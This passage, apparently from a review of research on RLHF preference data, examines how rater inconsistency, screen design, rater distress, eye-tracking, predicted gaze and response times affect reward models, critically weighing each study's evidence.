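The claim with the most serious consequences is that inconsistent raters are also more lenient. For this Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

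inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores

Raters whose inconsistency was below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65.

High variance within a theme can also come from careful judgement. Suppose one rater gives five privacy prompts 80 each, while another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because some are more harmful than others. If the expected variance is 1,000 for both, the first rater's inconsistency is 0 and the second's is 0.8. The second rater has the lower average and counts as less consistent, even if they would give the same scores next week. PluriHarms contains both harmless and dangerous prompts, so ratings within a theme should vary. The correlation may partly reflect raters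 who call nearly everything in a theme harmful.

The researchers used the same measure to get their headline result, that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five raters and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They then compared panels from the whole group with panels from the more consistent half, so the filter removed half the raters rather than a few unreliable ones.

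The appendix reports that 17 prompts changed label, which is 18.6% only if the simulation covered about 91 prompts, a total the paper does not give. Panels from the less consistent half changed 11 labels, so some prompts were probably close to the dividing line. The simulation does not show which labels were right. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings and describe the effect of filtering on reward models as an open question.

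#### Inattention and random noise

Much of this inconsistency could come from careless raters who do have opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that it persists among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear cases, but they give no figures for this. Their own examples fit inattention rather well, since all 25 repeats that they classed as non-attitudes involved greetings, similar exchanges or simple facts, which an attentive rater should easily score the same way twice. They also argue that inconsistency varies with wording and content, which careless clicking wouldn't explain. The difference between average ratings of the two reactor prompts supports this, at least for that pair.

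Statisticians might instead say that existing tools can handle the problem, because a model can estimate the reliability of each rater and each item and give unreliable answers less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that different causes need different remedies, and that developers should discard non-attitudes but improve confusing questions. This is convincing for shared reactions to wording, because if every rater sees the same version of a question, no statistical model can estimate from their answers how another version would have changed them. It is less convincing for random answers, which the usual formula already treats as a sign that two responses are about equally good. Their other reply, that inconsistency leans towards leniency, depends on the variance measure.

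### How screen design and question order change the labels

Experiments can show the effect of the question more clearly than old datasets because researchers can randomly assign people to different versions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) did this with 917 people in the United States, who each labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000 for hate speech and for offensive language. Everyone had the same definitions, and only the layout and order of the questions differed.

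| Design | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

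People used each label least when both questions were on one screen. Satisficing could explain this, since someone who has ticked one box may move on without considering the other. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common, because it takes the fewest clicks. When people went through all the tweets for one label and then again for the other, they used each label less when it came second. The researchers suggest that people were tired. An earlier study they cite found a larger order effect. People labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

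The team then trained a separate BERT model, an older type of language model, on the labels from each design and tested each model on labels from all five. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tweets with and without the label, ranged from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech and from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language. A model trained on one design was no better at predicting labels from that design than labels from the others.

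The layout therefore had a clear effect on the labels and a modest one on the models' accuracy. Even so, a filter trained on labels from one layout could flag more posts than a filter trained on labels from another, and there are no correct answers to show which filter is better. Labels of this kind help train the classifiers that screen AI responses for harmful content. Kern and colleagues didn't test comparisons between AI responses, where the effects could be larger or smaller.

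### Using survey methods to collect better data

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that few AI researchers are trained in data collection, and that survey methodology could improve both training data and human feedback. Some of the evidence for this view comes from the tweet experiment, which Eckman and Kreuter also worked on. In slides from December 2025, Eckman (2025) recommends recruiting many different kinds of people, paying them adequately, writing instructions at an eighth-grade reading level, and testing both the instructions and the screens before use. She also recommends adjusting the labels to match the population that the raters should represent, and documenting every step.

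Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, a project with 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each would need 500 more, raising the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. They also propose writing a second version of some questions and giving each version to different raters, which takes time to write but adds little expense.

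Repeated questions are better for assessing a whole dataset than for judging individual raters. The researchers recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but even with 20, someone who tossed a coin every time would match at least 14 of their earlier choices about 6% of the time. Among 1,000 such raters, nearly 60 would look about as consistent as the participants in the three-day test.

Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend letting raters answer "unsure". This might remove some non-attitudes, but survey researchers disagree about how well it works. In 2002 Krosnick and colleagues reported that offering a "no opinion" option did not make the remaining answers more reliable. Some people seem to choose that option to save effort, even when they could give a meaningful answer.

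None of these researchers has shown that a reward model trained on data collected this way leads to better AI responses. Researchers could test this directly by spending half of a budget on ordinary comparisons and half on fewer comparisons with repeats and tested wording, then training a model on each set. People who had no part in collecting the data could then compare the two models' responses.

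### A proposal to study raters' working conditions

The same rater may also judge differently after six hours of reading about abuse than at the start of the day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distressed raters come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The paper sets out a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but has no results yet.

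Their calculation shows why a small effect could matter. Suppose raters are under strain for 20% of judgements, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting response. If they would otherwise split evenly, the overall share choosing it rises by 3 percentage points, to 53%. A reward model that fits this share scores the comforting response 0.12 higher. The ideal model trained under the RLHF objective then multiplies the odds of that response by exp(0.12/β), where β is the weight of the objective's penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds more than triple. The 20% and 15-point figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured either.

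Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and we assume that judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their average is only about as precise as the average of 48 independent raters.

The evidence that such work is distressing comes mainly from content moderation, where people have described violent material, high quotas and little psychological support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses. They predict that raters will prefer comforting responses more as they see more distressing content, but only companies hold the records needed to check this. Outsiders could test whether models are especially comforting in reply to distressed users, but a company may have trained its model to respond that way on purpose, which would also explain the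 result.

Asking raters the same questions twice would test the hypothesis more directly. A company could show raters the same comparisons early and late in a shift, with some raters seeing distressing material in between and others seeing neutral material. If only the raters who saw distressing material moved towards comforting responses, that would support the hypothesis. If both groups became less consistent without moving towards or away from comforting responses, tiredness would be the likelier cause.

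## Eye-tracking studies of people reading AI responses

Preference data don't record what raters read, so a rater who makes the same choice twice may still have read only the first line of each response. To study what raters read, some researchers have turned to eye-tracking, which psycholinguists have long used to study how people process text. An eye tracker uses cameras to estimate where on the screen a person is looking. A few studies have recorded people's gaze while they judged AI responses. Others have trained reward models on gaze data that a program predicted from the text, without recording any raters.

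### What eye movements show about reading

A reader's eyes rest on one point for about a quarter of a second, which is called a fixation, and then jump to the next. Suppose someone is reading "your bread is flat because the yeast was old". They look at "yeast" for 250 milliseconds, go back to "bread" for 200, return to "yeast" for 150 and then move on to "old". Four common measures describe how they read "yeast":

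| Measure | What it includes | Value for "yeast" |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | The first fixation on the word | 250 ms |
| Go-past time | All fixations from reaching the word until moving to the right of it, including any on earlier words | 600 ms |
| Total reading time | All fixations on the word itself | 400 ms |
| Number of fixations | How often the reader looked at the word | 2 |

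Longer reading times usually mean that a word was harder to process. People look longer at words that are long, rare or hard to predict from context. A long first fixation suggests that the reader had trouble recognising the word, while a long go-past time suggests trouble fitting it into the sentence.

Gaze is only indirect evidence of what a person is thinking. A rater may look at a statistic for a long time because it is impressive, because it seems wrong or because the sentence around it is badly written. People's eyes can also keep moving along the lines while they think about something else. Readers also take in words they don't look at directly. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that readers of left-to-right text pick up information from 3 or 4 letters to the left of a fixation and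 14 or 15 to the right.

### Reading preferred and rejected responses

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they judged AI responses in a laboratory. The 360 prompts came from OASST1, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had ranked. For each prompt, the researchers used the two responses furthest apart in the ranking. Each participant judged responses to about 30 prompts, reading and rating each response on a separate screen and then choosing between the two. All participants had at least a master's degree, and at most three people read any one text.

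Participants spent longer per word on rejected responses, with longer first fixations and more fixations per word. These differences were statistically reliable but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the differences follow a bell curve, people read the rejected response more slowly in about 58% of pairs. Skin conductance was almost the same for chosen and rejected responses.

"Rejected" here refers to the volunteers' rankings in OASST1, not the participants' own preferences, so the longer reading times don't by themselves show that people linger over text they dislike. The participants' own choices matched those rankings only 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If reading time depended only on a reader's own preference, the mismatches would cancel most of the effect, so the difference in reading time between the responses that readers themselves chose and rejected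 would have to be about six times the reported one.

A likelier explanation is that the rejected texts were different to read; for example, they were shorter. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a later webcam study, found that people finish short responses quickly and then reread them, which adds to the reading time per word. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not adjust for response length.

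The researchers also used a model to predict reading times for the same texts. The model was trained on recordings of people reading ordinary sentences and had no information about the participants or their choices. It still predicted longer first fixations on the rejected responses, by about as much as the participants' recordings showed, and slightly longer total reading times. At least part of the difference therefore seems to come from the texts.

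### Comparing readers with language models

A language model also gives some words more weight than others, through a mechanism called attention. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ranked the words of each response by how much attention a model gave them and by how long people looked at them, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation was highest for BERT and similar models, which process text in both directions, and lower for text generators such as Llama and Mistral. It was generally higher for the standard version of Llama 3.1 than for the versions trained to follow instructions or to serve as reward models. For reward models, it was higher when they received the prompt along with the response.

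Some text generators matched readers more closely on preferred responses, but some versions of BERT did so on rejected ones. Word length may explain part of the match, because people look longer at long words, and the researchers summed the attention to each word's parts, so words with more parts tend to score higher. They also used whichever layer of each model matched people best. The correlations don't show that models and people find the same words important for the same reason, or that a model that matches readers better also predicts their choices better.

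### Adding predicted gaze to a reward model

Recording gaze for thousands of comparisons would be expensive, so Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, used predicted gaze instead. Their method, GazeReward, has four steps:

1. A gaze predictor takes the prompt and response and estimates reading measures for each token. One predictor gives only total reading time. Another gives all four measures described above and the proportion of people who would look at the word. Both learned from recordings of people reading English text, and they stay fixed from then on.
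2. A small neural network converts these numbers into vectors of the same length as those that represent the text inside the reward model.
3. The gaze vectors are either placed in front of the text vectors or added to the vectors of the matching tokens.
4. The reward model scores the combined input, and training uses ordinary preference data and the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

The researchers trained reward models on about 6,600 pairs from OASST1 or 5,900 from HelpSteer2, another public dataset. They tested each on new pairs from the same dataset, and tested the OASST1 models on the RewardBench benchmark as well. The table gives accuracy without gaze and then with the best version of GazeReward:

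| Test data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 65.9% → 70.2% | 65.5% → 71.5% | 66.3% → 71.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 54.7% → 62.3% | 53.3% → 62.4% | 54.1% → 58.7% |
| RewardBench | 46.9% → 58.4% | 50.9% → 58.5% | 41.2% → 60.5% |

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report relative gains, which sound larger than gains in percentage points. The increase from 53.3% to 62.4% is 9.1 percentage points, but 17% in relative terms. The OASST1 and HelpSteer2 test sets had only 416 and 364 pairs, so the gains there amount to 17 to 33 more correct answers. The reported gains are also somewhat larger than a typical version would achieve, because they come from the best of up to six versions.

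The models without gaze scored little better than the 50% expected by chance on HelpSteer2, and about chance or worse on RewardBench. Reversing all of Mistral's choices on RewardBench would have raised its score from 41.2% to 58.8%, almost as high as the score of the version with gaze. The researchers attribute the low RewardBench scores to small models and small training sets. Predicted gaze might add much less to a reward model that already works well.

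### Spreading attention around each fixation

GazeReward assigns reading time only to the word under the reader's gaze. Lee and colleagues changed this to reflect the fact that people also take in neighbouring words. Their method shares out each token's predicted reading time among the tokens around it, giving a token at distance d a weight of

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

and then scaling the weights so that the total time stays the same. One value of σ applies to the left and another to the right, and the reward model learns both during training. In one setting the averages were 0.80 and 3.47. With those values, a token in the middle of a long response keeps about 19% of its time, while tokens to its left get 9% and those to its right 72%.

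On OASST1, this raised accuracy from 69.2% to 74.8% with Llama 3 8B and from 68.4% to 74.7% with the Instruct version. The gains were less than 2 points when the gaze vectors were added to the text vectors instead of placed in front of them. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 62.6% on HelpSteer2 and from 65.7% to 74.2% on UltraFeedback. The baseline in all these comparisons is GazeReward's original method, and the study does not include a reward model without gaze.

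The researchers also tried simpler ways of spreading the time, using Llama 3 8B and OASST1:

| How reading time is spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not spread | 69.2% |
| Equally over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.2% |
| Bell curve, fixed at four times as wide on the right | 71.5% |
| Bell curve with one learned width for both sides | 74.2% |
| Bell curve with a learned width for each side | 74.8% |

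Human attention while reading extends about four times as far to the right as to the left. Fixing the curve at that ratio gained about 2 points, compared with 5 for a learned curve with no asymmetry. On HelpSteer2, the learned curve was wider on the left, the opposite of the human pattern. The largest gain was on UltraFeedback, where a language model gave the ratings, so how people see words on a page can't have influenced them.

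Smoothing the predictions may simply make training more stable. Without it, accuracy on OASST1 had a standard deviation of 4.9 points across the six training runs, compared with 1.3 for the full method. Lee and colleagues suggest that smoothing stabilizes training by making the reward model less sensitive to an error in the prediction for a single token. They also acknowledge that the asymmetry cannot account for the whole gain.

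### What predicted gaze can add

Predicted gaze contains no new observation of the rater. If g is the gaze predicted from prompt x and response y, then

P(choice | x, y, g) = P(choice | x, y)

because anyone who has the text and the predictor can calculate g. Two raters who disagree about a pair get the same predicted gaze, and so does a rater who never looked at one of the responses.

Predicted gaze can still help a reward model that has only a few thousand training examples. The gaze predictor has learned from real readers which words people tend to dwell on, and the reward model would otherwise have to learn from its own examples whether anything similar matters. In the same way, a column of word lengths adds no new information to a spreadsheet of words, but it may make a pattern easier to find.

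GazeReward's gains might also come partly from the additional network or the longer input, because its baseline was the same reward model without the gaze vectors. Researchers could check this by shuffling the predicted times among the words. If the gains remained, gaze would not be the cause. Researchers could also replace the times with word length and frequency, and if these worked as well, eye-tracking data would be unnecessary. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report neither test.

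### Training language models with gaze

A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a better language model. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, tested this step on two 7-billion-parameter models. One of their methods used a reward model with predicted gaze. The other kept an ordinary reward model but divided its score R among the tokens of the response according to their predicted reading times t:

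reward for token i = R · exp(tᵢ) / Σ exp(tⱼ)

A single score for the whole response gives the model no information about which words affected it. Dividing the score among the words gives most of the credit to those that people are likely to look at longer. These are mainly verbs and nouns, and the average verb had about seven times the predicted reading time of a word like "the".

Both methods made training faster. One model reached a stable score in 22 to 28 steps instead of 41, and the other in about 30 instead of 53. The final scores were about the same with and without gaze. In earlier work that Galliamov and colleagues cite, dividing the reward according to the reward model's own attention also sped up training. Galliamov and colleagues did not compare gaze with attention, so it is unclear which is the better guide. A separate reward model scored the results, and no people judged them.

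Researchers have also used recorded gaze to train language models. *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland, 2024) used eye-tracking feedback with DPO to control the sentiment of generated text. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) also added gaze to DPO, but tested it on judgements of whether sentences are grammatical.

Chang and colleagues came closest to a full test with AI responses. They recorded webcam gaze and mouse movements from 59 crowdworkers who asked AI models about topics of their choice and judged the responses. Reward models that used only the text correctly predicted choices between two responses about 55% of the time, compared with 64% when the recorded behaviour was added. The recordings add information that the text doesn't contain, because they show what a particular person did with a particular response.

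The 64% may be somewhat too high. The researchers picked the 50 most useful features from all the data, including the pairs they later tested the reward model on. They also kept recording while people filled in their ratings below the responses, so some mouse movements may reflect a choice the person had already made. Removing the mouse data lowered accuracy more than removing the gaze data, although gaze was more useful for short responses, which people can read without scrolling.

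Chang and colleagues assume that people spend longer reading responses they like, while in OASST-ETC people read the rejected responses more slowly. Both can be true, since someone may read every word of a good response but reread parts of a confusing one. Researchers training a reward model therefore can't treat more reading time as a sign of approval unless they know how the person spent it.

The team then used its reward model to choose preferred responses for training eight language models with DPO. Response quality improved nearly three times as much as with a text-only reward model (0.35 compared with 0.12), and both human annotators and an LLM judge gave the trained models' responses higher scores. This seems to be the only study where people judged responses from models trained on a reward that includes gaze. The reward also used mouse movements, so the study doesn't show how much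 gaze contributed. To find out, researchers could train one model with mouse data alone and another with both, then have new raters compare their responses.

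## Response times as evidence of how strongly a rater prefers a response

Any rating website can record how long a rater takes to choose, without the camera needed to record gaze. Psychologists call this the response time, meaning the person's response and not the AI's. People usually choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. Response times might therefore show how strongly a rater prefers the chosen response, while preference data only show which one they chose.

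A reward model can learn the strength of a preference from how often raters choose each response, but in large-scale RLHF raters typically judge each pair only once. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for seeking better information about strength. If a rater strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they presumably prefer B to C, so there is no need to ask. Strength also matters when outcomes are uncertain. A system's choice between a safe, mediocre action and one that usually works well but occasionally fails badly should depend on how much worse the failure is.

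Developers can ask raters how strong their preference is, but this takes extra effort, and people don't always judge their own certainty well. Response times take almost no effort to record. In 1979, the marketing researcher Tyzoon Tyebjee proposed using them to measure how strongly people prefer a brand.

### The drift-diffusion model

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced the drift-diffusion model in 1978, and researchers have since applied it to choices between foods, advertisements and sums of money. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero, and evidence for response A pushes it up while evidence for response B pushes it down. On average it moves at a rate v, which is the difference in value between A and B for this rater, but random noise also pushes it around. If the total reaches an upper threshold a, the rater chooses A. If it reaches −a first,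 the rater chooses B. The model predicts that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a / v) · tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If the two responses are equally good, v is 0 and the mean time is a².

The first formula is Bradley–Terry with β = 2a, so a threshold of 1/2 gives the usual version with β = 1. The drift-diffusion model therefore makes the same predictions about choices, but also predicts response times. The table shows both for a = 1/2, with time in the model's own units. In the last column, choosing the better response counts as 1 and choosing the other counts as −1.

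| Difference in value (v) | Chance of choosing the better response | Mean time | Mean choice divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.231 | 2 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.190 | 4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.121 | 8 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 | 12 |

Choices are more informative than response times when the difference is small, but less informative when it is large. Raising v from 0 to 1 moves the choice probability from 50% to 73.1% but shortens the mean time by only 8%. Raising v from 4 to 6 adds less than 2 percentage points to the choice probability but cuts the mean time by 31%. To distinguish v = 4 from v = 6 by two standard errors, a researcher would need roughly 330 choices or about 25 response times for each pair of responses. These estimates assume that the model is right and that the recorded time includes only the time spent deciding.

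The last column, the mean choice divided by the mean time, always equals v/a, because the mean choice is tanh(av) and the mean time is (a/v)tanh(av). This ratio therefore keeps growing in proportion to the difference in value, even when nearly every choice goes the same way.

Response times can also help separate a rater's caution from the size of the difference they see, which choices alone can't do. Suppose a careful rater has a threshold of 1 and sees a difference in value of 1, while a hasty rater has a threshold of 1/2 and sees a difference of 2. Both choose the better response 88.1% of the time, but the careful rater takes four times as long on average. The ratio of choice to time doesn't fully correct for the difference in caution. It is 1 for the careful rater and 4 for the hasty one, although the hasty rater's preference is only twice as strong. A method that compares response times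 between people therefore needs to allow for differences in caution.

### Estimating preferences from choices and times

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used the ratio in an algorithm that chooses which pairs of options to show a person. The algorithm records each choice before picking the next pair. When a fixed amount of the person's time runs out, it has to identify the option the person likes best. Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine.

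For each pair that the person has judged several times, the method divides the mean choice by the mean decision time. It then fits a linear model that predicts this ratio from the features of the options, such as how highly the person rated each food beforehand. The usual method fits a logistic curve to the choices alone. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. The choices are nearly all the same, but a customer who skips one product instantly and another after hesitating probably dislikes the first one more.

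Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant's data from three experiments on choices between foods, which had 42, 31 and 39 participants. They then used the fitted models to simulate new choices and response times. With the same time budget, the algorithm that used response times misidentified the best option less often than the one that used only choices. The study does not report a percentage of data saved. In a separate test on artificial data, response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak, as the formulas predict.

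Another way to save data is to ask mainly about close pairs, where a choice is most informative. This strategy did worst in the tests based on food choices. The algorithm doesn't know in advance which pairs are close, and people take longest to choose between them.

All the simulated participants followed the drift-diffusion model, which gave the method an advantage it might not have with real people. The method also relies on repeated answers to the same question. Dividing a single choice by a single response time gives a very poor estimate, because a decision that happens to be fast can produce a very large ratio.

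In ordinary preference data, where each pair may have only one choice, a developer could train a second model to predict the mean time for each pair. But mistakes in those predictions would then distort the rewards. If the true difference in value is 2 and the predicted time is 25% too long, the ratio gives 1.6. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss function that is much less sensitive to such mistakes. It starts from a rough estimate r₁ of the difference in value, which can come from ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and then finds the r that minimises the average of

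(Y − (T − t) · r₁ − r · t)²

Here Y is the choice (coded as 1 or −1), T is the recorded time, t is the predicted mean time, and the threshold a is 1. Without the middle term, minimizing the loss would give the r that makes r · t match the mean choice, so any error in t would cause an error in r. The middle term corrects for this using the gap between the recorded and predicted times. In the example above, a rough estimate of 1.8 gives a final answer of 1.96. The remaining 2% error is the 10% error in the rough estimate multiplied by the 20% error that the simple ratio would have made.

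Sawarni and colleagues also prove that response times can reduce estimation error when the reward is a linear function of known features. With choices alone, the error grows exponentially as the differences in value get larger, because raters hardly ever choose the worse response, and those rare choices provide most of the information about how strongly they prefer the better one. The error grows far more slowly, at a polynomial rate, when response times are included.

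Sawarni and colleagues simulated all their response times, including those in a test with Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images. They used an existing image-scoring model in place of human raters. The difference between its scores for two images set the drift rate, and the drift-diffusion model then produced a choice and a time. The new loss recovered the scores more accurately than either training on choices alone or using the simple loss without the correction. Sawarni and colleagues give no single figure for the data saved. The experiment shows that the method works on complicated inputs when the assumptions hold, but it does not test the method on human response times.

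### Ranking times within comparable groups

ResponseRank, by Kaufmann and colleagues, makes weaker assumptions. An easy decision by a slow reader may take longer than a hard decision by a fast one, so the method compares times only within a group, such as the choices of one rater. It uses only the order of the times, not their exact values. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a reward difference of 0 at the end. It then trains the reward model to make this ranking probable.

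Suppose a rater makes one choice in 5 seconds and another in 20. Let s₁ be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one in the fast comparison, and let s₂ be the same difference in the slow one. The probability of the ranking is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the probability is 49%. If the reward model's values are reversed, it is 22%, so training pushes the scores further apart for the fast choice. The imaginary comparison, which contributes the 1 in each denominator, keeps both differences positive, so the chosen response scores higher. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so a developer can include choices without response times by putting each in its own group.

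Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with simulated response times, in which some groups were systematically faster than others. ResponseRank did as well as Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. It needed the largest share when the drift-diffusion model generated the data, because those times were the noisiest. A rival method that treated time as inversely proportional to the difference in value, using the same formula for every group, did worse than ignoring the times. Shuffling the times made ResponseRank much less accurate, so most of its advantage came from the information in the times rather than the change in training method.

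### Raters with different preferences

Pooling choices from raters who disagree can hide how strongly each side feels. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A with a difference in value of 2, while 30% prefer B with a difference of 6. With a = 1/2, A wins 62% of the choices, so a reward model will score A higher. But the average difference in value is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, which favours B. The raters who prefer B also choose more than twice as fast, which is some evidence that their preference is stronger.

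*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover this average even when every choice comes from a different anonymous person. The method gives each choice a weight that depends on its response time, then averages the weighted choices. With a threshold of 1/2, a choice made in 0.05 units of time gets a weight of 8, one made in 0.1 gets 3, and one made in 0.2 gets about 0.65. The paper proves that only one smooth weighting function gives the right average whatever the mix of preferences. The weights depend on the threshold, which the method estimates from the same response times, mostly the fastest ones.

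Besides artificial data, they used real response times from an experiment in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum after a delay of up to a year. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices and took the average as the correct answer. They then removed the identities and tried to recover this average from random samples of the choices. A score of 1 means the method found exactly the right balance between money and delay. Bradley–Terry levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, while the method that also used response times reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices. More choices would not have closed this gap, so the advantage can't be expressed as a percentage of data saved. But both scores are very high, and the practical gain on this task was small.

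The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If raters who prefer B are hastier than those who prefer A, the method will exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may vary between people and over time, and discuss possible adjustments. Someone who clicks quickly at random without reading would also get as much weight as someone with a very strong preference. A few such raters could add a lot of noise to the average and make the estimated threshold too low.

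A reward model could instead adapt to each rater. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from a few examples of their choices, without retraining. They tested it on simulated people and on real choices and response times from one of the experiments that Li and colleagues had used. In that experiment, 42 people chose between gambles that each offered an equal chance of receiving one of two foods. Sun, Xu and Wei trained a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on most of the participants and set a few aside to serve as an unfamiliar type of person. The table shows how accurately it predicted that group's choices.

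| Examples of the new group's choices | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Eight examples with response times were more useful than 16 without them. This is the clearest sign in these studies that real response times can reduce the amount of data needed, although it comes from a single small experiment on food. Response times didn't always help with simulated people. Adding them raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for simulated people unlike those in its training data, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for those similar to the training data.

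Sun and colleagues call adapting to new people from choices alone fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified one-layer network that must convert average choices into preferences by a fixed linear rule. Under the same assumptions, fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to enough of the new person's choices would recover their preferences. Response times may still be valuable when a developer has only a handful of choices from each person.

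### Reading, typing and distraction

People can take in a snack or a sum of money at a glance, but AI responses may run to hundreds of words. Li and colleagues' estimated thresholds imply that a typical participant in the food experiments took an average of one to two seconds to decide between equally good options. Reading two 300-word responses at 240 words a minute takes two and a half minutes, so the recorded time would mostly reflect the length of the text and the rater's reading speed. Because slow choices are treated as weak preferences, a reward model trained on these times might learn that raters have weaker preferences between two long responses than between two short ones.

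In the drift-diffusion model, this is called non-decision time, which covers everything a person does apart from weighing the options. Researchers subtract it from the response time. In the food experiments it averaged between 0.37 and 0.75 seconds, and Li and colleagues found that ignoring it made almost no difference to their results. That finding is unlikely to hold for long texts. In the table for a = 1/2, the ratio of choice to time is 50% higher for v = 6 than for v = 4. Adding 1 unit of reading time, roughly ten times the decision time, to both response times reduces this difference to 7%.

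Subtracting reading time requires an accurate estimate of it. Sawarni and colleagues note that non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks, and their loss function limits the effect of small errors in the estimate. But a 10% error in an estimate of two and a half minutes is 15 seconds, far longer than the decisions in the food experiments. Reading and deciding may also overlap. A rater who notices a serious mistake in the first line may decide before reading the rest, so there may be no separate decision time to measure.

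Distraction also adds noise, because a rater who is interrupted during a comparison will seem to have found it very difficult. Li and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' attention varies, and suggest using eye-tracking to identify unreliable times. For one of the food datasets, they discarded times below 200 milliseconds and those far above the average. Sawarni and colleagues limit how much any one long time can count, mainly because their proof requires it. Such rules reduce the effect of extreme times but don't detect a rater who looks away for ten seconds.

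Of these five studies, only ResponseRank used response times from people comparing AI responses. Kaufmann and colleagues took the times from MultiPref, the dataset that Ferrara and colleagues used to test BA-DPO. They grouped the comparisons by rater and text length, so that long pairs were not ranked against short ones, and trained reward models on the rankings. The times did not help, and the researchers conclude that response time is not a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset.

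They think the most likely reason for the failure is that MultiPref's raters, besides choosing a response, also recorded how strong their preference was, judged the responses on separate qualities such as truthfulness, and justified their answers. A rater who chose instantly but wrote a careful explanation would have a long recorded time. The experiment can't show whether the failure came from these extra tasks or whether decision times for long texts contain little information about the strength of a preference.

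Other measures of strength did better than response times on the same data. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how far the four raters of each pair agreed, accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points. The method matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but it requires paying four people to judge every pair. Ranking by whether raters called their preference slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

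Kaufmann and colleagues also trained reward models on random rankings, a kind of control that the studies of predicted gaze lacked. Even these models beat the main Bradley–Terry baseline on new MultiPref pairs, apparently because the ranking method reduces overfitting. The advantage disappeared on RewardBench 2. An improvement over Bradley–Terry on similar data is therefore not enough alone to show that response times contain useful information.

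Echenique and colleagues argue that developers should start recording response times, which standard preference datasets generally leave out. Sun and colleagues caution that reliable times may be hard to collect in practice. None of the five studies used response times to train a language model that writes responses, so it is unknown whether using them this way would improve the responses.

Researchers could first check, without training a model, whether response times indicate how strongly raters prefer one long text over another. Raters would read both responses, press a key when they had finished, and choose one before filling in anything else. Some days later, they would judge the same pairs again. If quick choices reflect strong preferences, raters should repeat their quick choices more often than their slow ones, even among pairs of similar length.

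## Disagreement between raters and ways to combine their judgements

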